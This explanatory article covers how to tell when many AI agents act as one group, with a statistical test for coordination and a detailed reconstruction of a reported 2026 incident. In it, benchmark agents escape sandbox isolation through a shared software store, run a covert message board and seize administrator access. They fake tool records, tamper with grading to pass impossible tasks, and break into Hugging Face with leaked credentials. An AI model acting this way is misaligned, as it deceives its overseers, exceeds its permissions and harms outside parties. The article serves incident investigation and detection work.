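# Recognising when many AI agents act as one system, and working out what the whole is for

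## What it means for many AI agents to act as one

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It might search the web, run a program or edit a file, and it takes in the result of each step before choosing the next. One run of an agent is a *session*. Each session has its own context, which is the text the model can draw on while it works, and its own *transcript*, which records the instructions, the tool calls and their outputs, and the model's written reasoning if the operator keeps it. One model can run in thousands of sessions at once, but text from one session reaches another only if a person, a program or a shared file carries it there.

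Companies now put many agents on one job. Often an *orchestrator*, which can be an agent, an ordinary program or a person, splits the task and hands the parts to other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agents that receive the parts generally cannot see the full task. This makes the task hard to recognise by reading transcripts one at a time. Suppose someone wants a dossier on a company's staff. One session collects job titles, another summarises conference talks, and another tidies a spreadsheet of names. Each transcript looks like office work, and none contains the dossier. To recognise the larger task, an observer has to compare sessions and have some idea of what would count as evidence that they belong together.

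### What people mean by "swarm"

Such a group is usually called a "swarm", but people use the word for arrangements that have little in common, and news reports use it loosely. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, defines a swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, and likens it to a colony of bees, which allocate tasks without direction from the queen. To apply this definition, an observer must already know the goal, which is what someone reading a pile of transcripts is trying to find out.

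The study of animals gives a stricter sense. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay on how agents describe themselves, notes that there is no strict definition but lists the usual features: the behaviour belongs to the collective and not to any single member (emergence), nobody leads, members respond only to their neighbours, and each follows simple rules. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) explains the two standard models. In Boids, a simulation of flocking, each bird keeps clear of close neighbours, moves towards their average position and matches their average velocity. Together these rules produce a flock, though none of them describes one. In ant colony optimisation, each ant prefers short paths with a lot of pheromone and leaves pheromone on the path it took, while old deposits evaporate. The ants converge on a good path without exchanging messages. Biologists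 call this kind of coordination, through marks in a shared medium, *stigmergy*, and AI agents can do the same with files.

In other respects, AI agents fit the animal picture badly. The individual agents are not simple. When Rahman and colleagues replaced the coded rules in Boids with prompts to a language model, thirty short trials with three birds took 1,054 seconds, against 3.5 for the ordinary program. Communication need not be local either, since every session may be able to read the same message board. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, rejects the animal label altogether for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. He calls them a "tribe" because they developed norms and institutions. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026),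 about 1,200 agents met on a message board and ended up in a hierarchy with a boss and assigned jobs.

Engineers often use "swarm" to mean something close to the opposite of a flock. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Agent Swarm" as a hierarchy in which a single orchestrator plans, creates subagents while the work is under way, runs them in parallel and combines their results. Each subagent has its own role, underlying model, set of tools and local context. Because subagents may differ in all four, an observer who looks for sessions that resemble each other could miss an orchestrated swarm entirely. Google's product documentation for *Swarm (/swarm)* describes another arrangement, in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

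In *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era*, Stanley avoids the argument about leaders by defining the work rather than the agents that do it. An *operation* is a distributed meta-task that someone pursues through many agents, sessions, channels and identities, often while trying to keep them unlinked. Stanley's example is a series of requests to a software company's support desk, from different regions and under different names, each testing another edge case of the account recovery procedure. Each ticket looks like a customer with a problem, but together they amount to a search for the weakest procedure.

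A definition that accommodates the useful part of all this is that a swarm is a set of sessions whose actions depend on one another and serve a joint undertaking, with or without a leader. Both halves matter. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, apply their term to any population of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict from aligning the agents individually. That includes rivals who ruin a fishery by competing. Their actions depend on one another, but they have no joint undertaking, so by the narrower definition they are not a swarm. (Researchers on social platforms have their own five-part definition of *malicious* swarms.)

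### Three situations that look alike

If twenty sessions open the same obscure file within a minute, an orchestrator may have told them to. Or one session may have found the file and left a note in a shared folder, which the others followed. Or the file may be the first search result for a phrase in a prompt that all twenty received, in which case nothing passed between them.

Orchestrated work has a centre, and a record of how the work was divided exists somewhere, even if the observer cannot access it. Self-organised work has no such record at the start. It leaves traces in whatever medium the agents used, and a leader may emerge later, as happened at Hugging Face. In the remaining case, the sessions behave alike without any coordination because they share a *common cause*, which may be a model, prompt, task or event.

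Common causes are widespread in AI because many sessions run on a few models. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when agents that share a model fail on the same inputs. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson distinguishes two ways bad behaviour can appear in many agents at once. Agents may pick it up from each other, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website, may trigger it in each of them separately. These need different remedies, because cutting the channel between agents stops them from spreading the behaviour to each other but doesn't fix a bad page that they all read.

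In one public example, between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI agents in a timed research exercise found that they could write to a small German-language wiki and used it to pass information to one another. A volunteer moderator deleted their pages. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) found that agents under 53 different names recreated deleted pages. Murtuza doesn't interpret this as a concerted campaign, because each agent could have reacted to a deletion by itself. Many of the same agents demonstrably did coordinate by passing each other answers, but that doesn't mean everything they did in parallel was coordinated.

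### Dependence left over after the shared context

The distinction has a formal version. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the actions of $n$ sessions, and let $C$ be the shared context: everything that reaches the sessions from outside the group, including the model and its training, the prompt, the task, the available files and the events of the day. Sessions that don't coordinate satisfy

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid C).$$

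This means that once $C$ is fixed, knowing what one session did doesn't help predict what another did. Coordination appears as dependence that remains after conditioning on $C$.

Suppose two copies of a model must each open file A or file B, and the prompt makes each copy choose A with probability 0.9. Without any contact, both choose A with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and both choose B with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so they agree 82% of the time. High agreement alone is therefore not evidence that the copies are acting as one. If they agreed 97% of the time while each still chose A 90% of the time, the extra agreement would need explaining. Dependence can also lower agreement. Two copies that divide the files between them never choose the same one, and an observer should expect a competent team to divide its work.

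The answer depends on what $C$ includes. Suppose half of all tasks use a wording that leads each copy to choose A, again with probability 0.9, and the other half use a wording that leads each copy to choose B with the same probability. Both copies always get the same wording. Over all the tasks, each copy chooses A half of the time, so an observer who doesn't know about the two wordings expects 50% agreement but finds 82%. The extra 32 points look like coordination, but they come entirely from leaving the wording out of $C$.

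An observer can also put too much into $C$. If it includes the orchestrator's instructions or the notes on the message board, the leftover dependence may vanish, because each member is then carrying out its part of a known plan. Those messages are how the group coordinates, so they count as part of the group, and $C$ must include only what is outside it. The test also needs variation in what the sessions choose. If every session chooses A every time, the formula holds whether or not they communicate.

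The formula is based on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated variables must share a common cause. *Coordination Requires a Common Cause in Quantum Theory* (2026) cautions that when the joint distribution of many variables fails to factorise, the principle guarantees shared causes only for pairs of them. Finding leftover dependence among fifty sessions therefore doesn't show that all fifty belong to one group.

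A common cause can make AI agents fail together even when they aren't colluding. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured this effect in teams where three copies of one model each judged the same teammate. With the Claude models, all three copies were wrong together between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. A statistical model that included only each teammate's difficulty and each AI model's accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate, so most of the surplus came from some teammates being hard to read. Some of the rest was specific to the AI model, with a further factor of 1.66 for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for Claude Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini. An analyst who compared the results only with the independent rate could have mistaken the whole surplus for collusion.

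In that experiment the researchers controlled the task and chose the models, but outside a laboratory $C$ is rarely fully known. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, reconstructed the wiki episode from its public archive and later from the wiki's request log, without the agents' prompts, their configuration or the logs of the software that ran them. The agents settled on common formats for their posts within a day. A newcomer whose first line already contained the word "cohort" may have read it on the wiki or may have been inclined to use it anyway. Lütje tried to settle this by checking which pages newcomers had requested before they first wrote. Of those that adopted the standard markers, 40.2% had earlier requested another page that carried them, compared with 31.7% of those that didn't. Lütje first took the gap as evidence that newcomers picked up the markers from pages they had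 read, then withdrew the claim, partly because agents with the same habits would choose similar pages anyway.

Better access reveals only part of $C$. A developer can look up the prompts, but $C$ also includes training, and nobody can tell just by reading a model's weights which habits training left behind. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Two sessions of such a model may share conventions for handing over work before they exchange any messages.

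### What agents do and what they state

There are two kinds of test for coordination. A *behavioural criterion* is based on what sessions do, including when they act, how they divide work, which files they share and how one depends on another. A *declarative criterion* is based on what agents or their operators state in messages, self-descriptions, registered identities and task records.

Stanley recommends looking for three behavioural signs, all from the pursuit of fraud rings. First, linked actors often take the same path through a procedure even when their names change. Second, they explore, then converge on whatever worked. Third, they change course together, so when one channel becomes harder, they all stop or move to another. Stanley considers this third sign the strongest, but it is also where a common cause is easiest to overlook, since a service that changes its rules gives every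 honest visitor a reason to change course on the same day.

Declarations can be far more direct. On the wiki, agents signed their posts and announced which round of questions they had confirmed. During the Hugging Face attack, some of them wrote of a "swarm" or a "collective". But agents can use these words without acting as a group. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the label itself may have spread through the message board. Lütje also cites an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents wrote plans to collude but then didn't collude.

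The two kinds of criteria can give conflicting results on the same data. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same wiki pages close together in time more often than expected by chance. The test found a highly significant effect in the opposite direction, with edits clustering within agents because single agents made long runs of edits to their own pages. But a search for the agents' own vocabulary ("relay", "cohort", "confirmed") marked 4,320 revisions, 31.6% of the total, as communication. Murtuza acknowledges that the timing test had limited power, but an observer with only timestamps would have concluded that the agents mostly worked separately.

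### Four questions, four kinds of observer

The question "Is this a swarm?" combines four questions that need different evidence: whether the sessions are linked, who belongs to the group, who directs it (if anyone does), and what the whole group is for.

An observer can be sure that agents coordinated, as they did on the wiki, but know much less about which agents took part or what the group was for. Lütje estimates about 876 runs of the exercise, and other ways of reconstructing them give 800 to 1,400. The log also contains 2,578 names under which no one saved a page or opened one for editing. An agent that only read the wiki belongs to the group if its later actions depended on what it read, which can't be determined from the log. Sharing answers looks like an attempt to do better on the task, but Lütje found no robust link between coordination and recorded progress. A group's *aggregate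 purpose*, the end that best explains its combined actions, may not show in its results.

Much depends on where the observer stands.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own agents | Full transcripts, prompts, configuration, reasoning where kept | Effects on other people's systems |
| Provider selling access to a model | Prompts and outputs from many accounts | The customer's own software, and who is behind each account |
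| Outside service that agents contact | Incoming requests: time, origin, content | Prompts, reasoning, often whether an AI sent the request |
| Public platform | Posts, edits, account names, sometimes reading logs | Private messages elsewhere, the instructions behind a post |

The developer sees the most and can use both kinds of criteria, provided somebody compares the transcripts. The outside service sees the least. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) calls this position "boundary-only", and harm is hard to detect from there because each visitor can stay within the rules while the collective does harm. The same paper mentions ALTEDA, a system between these extremes that looks for threats from groups of agents in application, network and system logs without reading any prompts or responses. More evidence can also become available later. The first archive of the wiki contained only what agents wrote,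 and the operator's request log later added some 5.2 million records, including what the agents had asked to read.

### How often a detector is right

A detector's *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both rates, so neither is much use without the other.

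Real swarms are presumably rare among the groups of sessions a monitor could examine, so even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If 10 of 10,000 groups are swarms, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9 swarms and about 100 groups that are not swarms, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be real. Comparing sessions in pairs would produce even more false alarms, because 10,000 sessions form almost 50 million pairs and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them.

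These rates are valid only if the test measures what it should, and Murtuza's first test on the wiki data did not. It compared the number of nearby edits by different agents with the number found after shuffling the agents' names at random. But the program had already removed every pair in which both edits came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were therefore "cross-agent", and no shuffle could produce more, giving an apparent sign of coordination with $p \approx 0.0005$. Murtuza noticed the error only because the total and cross-agent counts were identical. Busy pages were another problem, because nearly every visitor edits them. Adding eight general-purpose pages, including the front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the cross-agent share from 89% to 95%.

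Since some false alarms are unavoidable, Stanley proposes tying the response to the strength of the evidence. Strong links between sessions can justify extra identity checks or slower service. When the links are weak, the operator should mostly collect more data and be able to undo any action it takes.

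## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: how investigators identified the group

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI's run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in its own sandbox, intending to isolate them from the internet and from each other. But they could all install software from one internal store, a copy of the product Artifactory.

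*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Late on 8 July 2026, one agent found that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it wrote a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began handing out work.

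On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent worked out how to read files on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in, mostly to learn how the test would score them. At about 16:00 UTC an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. A large share of the agents stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

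### Who could see what

Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that a language model sorts the company's security alerts and that a correlation between alerts exposed the break-in. Hugging Face's analysts then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands in the log, so they ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. They attributed the campaign to "an autonomous agent framework" that worked through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes".

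From there, it was fairly easy for Hugging Face to recognise the actions as one campaign, because they all took place on its systems over a few days. But the company couldn't tell from the log how many agents were behind the sandboxes or what had set them going. It wrongly assumed that an attacker had picked either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Nobody had told the agents to go after Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

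OpenAI, by contrast, held records of the individual sessions but for weeks did not treat them as parts of one thing. An outage on 4 July led to the inquiry that took the store offline, but OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists earlier signs. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach, and other agents began finding such notes the next day. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the store as an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

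On 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the store down. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness the agents had used and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the messages. Cyber evaluations restarted the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand what the contact between agents meant. The alerts had concerned network traffic, an outage and unauthorised accounts, and the fixes dealt with those. Somebody at OpenAI had seen the coordination each time it surfaced, but nobody had investigated it.

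The two companies connected their evidence on 20 July. An alert the day before had led OpenAI's responders to an account at an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked.

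Matching credentials are weak evidence by themselves, because two unrelated intruders can pick up the same leaked key. OpenAI claims only that the match made a common incident possible. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store and the same outside storage account in its own records, which made coincidence much less plausible. Each company needed the other's findings to make this link.

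### From 20 million entries to 1,300 transcripts

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They started from the message board and worked back to the agents that had used it.

OpenAI had copied the relevant storage area on 20 July. It contained about 20 million files and folders, most of which were not messages. The agents had a habit that made the messages easy to pick out: they started each one with "zz". The tool they used to list the folders sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so anything beginning with "zz" appeared at the top. About 1.2 million entries had this prefix. The investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the remaining 18.8 million, and found nothing there that looked like intentional communication. (They weren't innocent, though. Most were traces of agents trying to cheat on cyber tasks, and fewer than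 5% looked like ordinary use of the store.)

Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files rather than separate messages. A folder name holds little text, so agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as an entry. The investigators used pattern-matching rules to assign 1,048,169 entries to 5,855 files. They could decode 4,489 of these files, and the others were incomplete or damaged. The rules could not classify another 81,751 entries, which mostly looked like more file fragments.

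That left about 63,000 messages, which equals the sum of three categories for the week to 13 July: questions and requests, results, and shared information. It excludes another 6,925 entries that were automated logs or coordination messages, such as telling others to hold off. Adding these and the week's 5,161 files gives about 75,000 items, which is consistent with the headline figure of "over 70,000 messages and files".

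A message's signature was poor evidence of who wrote it, because any agent could post under any name. One agent apologised for accidentally impersonating another and triggering an action nobody wanted. The investigators needed the transcripts to attribute messages reliably, but their first set turned out to be a bad sample.

OpenAI had assembled that set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The search missed most of the group's conversation about the attack. When the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 concerned the attack, and they could trace only 3 of those 15 to transcripts in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and could trace 25% of them.

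For the last visit, OpenAI searched for the channel instead, and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by the "zz" prefix. Of these 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 came from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the total was about 1,300.

The investigators then repeated the test with a fresh sample of 100 messages. An AI analyst found the exact action that had written the message in 93 cases. In 6 more it found the agent responsible but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had wiped part of it. One message had no identifiable author. The published breakdown of these cases adds up to 101, so it contains a small error. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and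 that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The sample roughly supports this. If the agents had produced only 95% of the activity, there would be about a 4% chance of finding at most one unattributable message in a sample of 100.

However, this test measures coverage of messages, while estimating the group's size requires coverage of agents. An agent that posted often is likely to appear in a sample of 100 messages, but one that posted once almost certainly won't, and one that only read can't. Investigators would therefore have identified these quieter agents only if the text search found them.

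### Readers, writers and participants

An agent could be a "member" of the group in several senses. Wijk and colleagues tracked which stage each agent had reached: it had not yet found the board, had read it, had written to it, was taking part in the attack, or had stopped taking part. The stages matter because an agent could read the board without joining the attack. One agent saw the attack under way, described it in its reasoning as malicious activity and decided to stay out. A text search counts that agent along with the ones that broke in.

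This is also why press reports about the incident contain several numbers that seem to conflict. They count different things.

| Figure | Who it includes | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main board at any time from 8 to 13 July | Transcripts that mention the board |
| 533 | Agents active on the board as the attack took off, after at least four hours there | Reconstructed times of each agent's activity |
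| Over 90% of the 533 | Those among them that joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly | AI classifier and reconstructed times |
| About 700 | Agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly prepared for it, at any time | AI classifier |

Over 90% of the 533 agents took part, which is at least 480. The other 170 to 220 participants must have come from outside the 533. Some arrived after the attack had started, and others may have searched for credentials earlier and finished before it took off. About 500 agents used the board but never took part. At most 53 of them were among the 533, so nearly all of them had left too early, arrived too late or spent little time on the board before the attack.

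Of all the agents that ever used the board, 58% took part. Among those that were well placed to join, the share was over 90%, which is the better guide to how an agent behaved once it had the chance.

The figure of 700 is less certain than the others. It comes from an AI classifier that searched every transcript for attacks on Hugging Face or activity that clearly supported them, including looking for leaked credentials. A stricter definition would give a smaller number. Wijk and colleagues don't report the classifier's detection rate or false-positive rate. They also give 700 as the number taking part by the afternoon of 11 July, so it is a round figure for both the peak and the total.

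### Signs that the agents depended on one another

Hundreds of agents running the same model on similar tasks might each decide independently to attack the same company. What shows that these agents were acting together?

The timing suggests that a single post drew most of the agents to Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were doing something connected with the company. After one agent posted a working way to read files from Hugging Face's server, the share rose to over 90%. The agents had different tasks and had started at different times, and their original instructions hadn't changed, but transcripts show agents reading about the discovery and then switching projects. One coordinator dropped a plan to interfere with the scoring program, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the new work.

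Less than a day later, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped, including all eleven that an AI analyst had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. This probably wasn't coordinated. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the runs, because two batches of agents with different start times stopped together and the investigators saw no discussion on the board of a moment when many budgets would run out. To someone watching from Hugging Face, the shutdown might have looked like an orderly withdrawal. Both the shutdown and the earlier switch to Hugging Face fit Stanley's sign of actors changing course together, but the shutdown very likely had a common cause, and the investigators needed the transcripts to tell the two events apart.

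The division of labour is harder to explain if the agents were not in contact. During the attack, agents specialised in "lanes", and a few coordinators assigned other agents to these lanes. Much of the earlier work had passed through the agent that took over the founder's notes. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random and traced their assignments, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

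Even at the top of that range, the coordinator would have reached only half the group. It also played only a minor part in the attack itself, which other agents led. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found only 25 whose reasons for joining included a direct assignment or a division of labour. So the group had several managers, and many members never worked for any of them.

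Shared conventions are weaker evidence, because copies of one model may invent the same thing separately. The board's mailboxes show both separate invention and copying. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder for its own incoming messages and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent on the same board created an inbox because the main listing had become too crowded. The agent treated the idea as new in its reasoning, so the investigators believe it hadn't copied the earlier mailbox. Some eight hours after that, another inbox appeared, and within seven minutes a different agent had inspected it, noted the advantage of a shorter list and made one for itself.

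Only the last step clearly shows one agent learning from another. On the German-language wiki, Lütje had only page requests to go on and could not tell copying from shared habit. Here the investigators could also read what the agent looked at and why it acted. The agents themselves sometimes misjudged whether others were copying. The board's founder apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, without realising how far this was because they had found its own messages.

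More telling are cases in which an agent acted on what another had failed to do. One team had agreed that a single member would maintain a file that they all needed. The file vanished, and its keeper didn't answer. A teammate had a copy, but its reasoning shows it hesitating to break the one-writer rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown so that others could object, and uploaded the copy when nobody did. The keeper eventually came back, thanked it and left it in charge. An observer reading only the second agent's transcript without the board would see a long delay followed by an upload, with no apparent reason for either. (The rules didn't always work this well. Another agent gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as permission.)

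Some agents also put their own task at risk for the group. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try things that might end their run. In one early case, an agent agreed to test something that could permanently crash its system, and promised to report back. It never did, and its transcript stops. Over the next ten minutes other agents became worried, then told everyone not to repeat the experiment. Someone who read only the volunteer's transcript would see an agent crash its own system for no benefit, because the benefit appears only in the other agents' decision not to try the same thing.

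This is strong evidence of dependence, since an agent concerned only with its own score has no reason to take such a risk, but it is weaker evidence of devotion to the group. Many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had seen the answer improperly, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one family of these experiments removed its own shortly before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too great.

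### What the agents shared before they met

The board also has a common cause. OpenAI erased the old messages on 6 July, and two days later agents were communicating through the store again. A smaller board appeared in another part of the store about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know it existed.

Training could have carried the habit over from the old board to the new ones, although nothing on the old board could have passed to them directly. According to OpenAI, the internal research model had trained while the old board was in use. OpenAI also believes that its models generalised from training with an official collaboration tool to using improvised channels. In some training runs, agents without the tool communicated anyway, and training reinforced the behaviour.

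The tasks also led agents to behave alike. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this set. Many agents therefore faced the same dead end, and they had learned to look for help in the same way. This explains why agents in separate sandboxes kept looking for each other, but which lane a particular agent took on the afternoon of 11 July depended on what others had written to it.

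### Members that the search could miss

Selecting transcripts by channel worked far better than selecting them by signs of intrusion, but it would miss any agent that cooperated only through another channel.

Agents also communicated through the smaller board, at least one other storage area, and the descriptive fields attached to stored items. They passed files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through its software store. The investigators found this plausible but didn't check it carefully.

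To estimate how much communication happened outside the store, the investigators relied on scans of their transcripts, which suggested that it was a small minority. This evidence is partly circular, because most of those transcripts were included for mentioning the main board. The scans therefore mainly show how much the board's users also communicated elsewhere, and provide little evidence about agents that never used the board. The 100-message test can't provide that evidence either, because all 100 messages came from the board.

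The search also covered only ExploitGym runs and stopped at 13 July, the end of the period that OpenAI had set for the investigation. The group's influence lasted longer. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first wave's method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. These agents' actions depended on what the first ones had done, even if the two sets never ran at the same time. Whether they belong to the same swarm is partly a matter of definition, but a count that ends on 13 July excludes them simply because they ran later.

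### How far to trust the transcripts

Nearly all of this reconstruction depends on transcripts, and the agents knew that transcripts existed. About 7% of the transcripts in the set contained falsified tool records. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and a separate search found no agent falsifying its written reasoning. The 7% figure is probably too low, though, because the classifier missed some cases, including one by the board's founder.

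OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors receive a different log, but neither report says that they do. A few altered test outputs are unlikely to change which agents count as members, because that judgement is based on thousands of messages that other agents received and answered. They do mean that a single transcript is weaker evidence than it appears.

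The transcripts recorded when each run started and ended, but not when each action happened, so the investigators estimated action times from moments when an agent had happened to see the real time. When they tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and because known times tend to cluster, the test is a weak check on long stretches without any. The estimates are accurate enough to show hundreds of agents changing projects over a morning, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

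The investigation's largest weakness may be its reliance on AI agents to read the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and could only spot-check the well over a thousand pages that came back. One analyst agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyst agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One account of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was deceptive.

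GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators worried that, as an analyst, it might be too lenient with agents like itself, or that reading about hundreds of cooperating agents might make it more likely to cooperate with them. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

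## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what the group was trying to do

In the ExploitGym run, each agent had to break into its target and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were told to use only the intended weakness and that any other approach would fail. The task involved no other agents and had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

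ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended weakness. For example, the agent that founded the message board had to use a bug whose output the target program threw away, so the bug could never reveal the flag. An agent in this position could give up or look for another way to pass. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up, and that they became more likely to use the board and join the attack as tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning. Individually, these agents wanted to pass, whether or not they solved the exercise.

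According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found a universal cheat in less than four hours. They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained its flag through the intended weakness, so they still needed to make the flag look honestly obtained. All the agents with impossible tasks had this problem, and a method that worked for one would work for the rest, so finding one became a joint project.

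The project had three main lines of work: replacing targets with versions that agents could break using the intended weakness, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. Wijk and colleagues believe these made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack. The attack grew out of this work, as agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

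There were four purposes: solve the exercise, get a pass, find a general way to satisfy the scorer, and learn how the scorer worked. The last two were means to a pass. But getting a pass by fooling the scorer doesn't accomplish the assigned task, so the agents' purpose already differed from OpenAI's before they broke into Hugging Face.

### Answers or information about the scorer

In the first public explanation, on 22 July, Willison (2026) wrote that the model had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, expected to find the same thing. After the investigators published their report in August, Willison wrote that the agents had carried out the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could exploit it.

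The theft theory was reasonable, since anyone watching from Hugging Face would have seen the agents stealing test material. OpenAI reports that they downloaded a 16 MB private archive and a 731 MB private file belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that closely resembles ExploitGym. But the downloads don't show what the agents wanted the material for.

The best argument against the theft theory is that the agents already had the flags. A worked solution that used the intended weakness would still have been valuable to them, but many of them were very confident that their task had no such solution.

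The agents had also been studying the scorer since 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face. Agents that only wanted answers would have had no use for this research. An agent stops running when it submits its answer and can't watch the scoring, so some agents left behind small programs that would send a report to the board when the scorer opened the flag file. At least a dozen agents offered files or suggestions for one attempt, which revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

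According to OpenAI, agents were already asking for material hosted on Hugging Face on 8 July. The search for credentials seems to have started the next morning with the board's founder, which asked whether anyone had them. It had found a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing another model's attempts at CyberGym tasks. Such records could contain solutions or clues about scoring.

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts could give each agent several labels.

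| Motive that the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, returning a favour | 21 |

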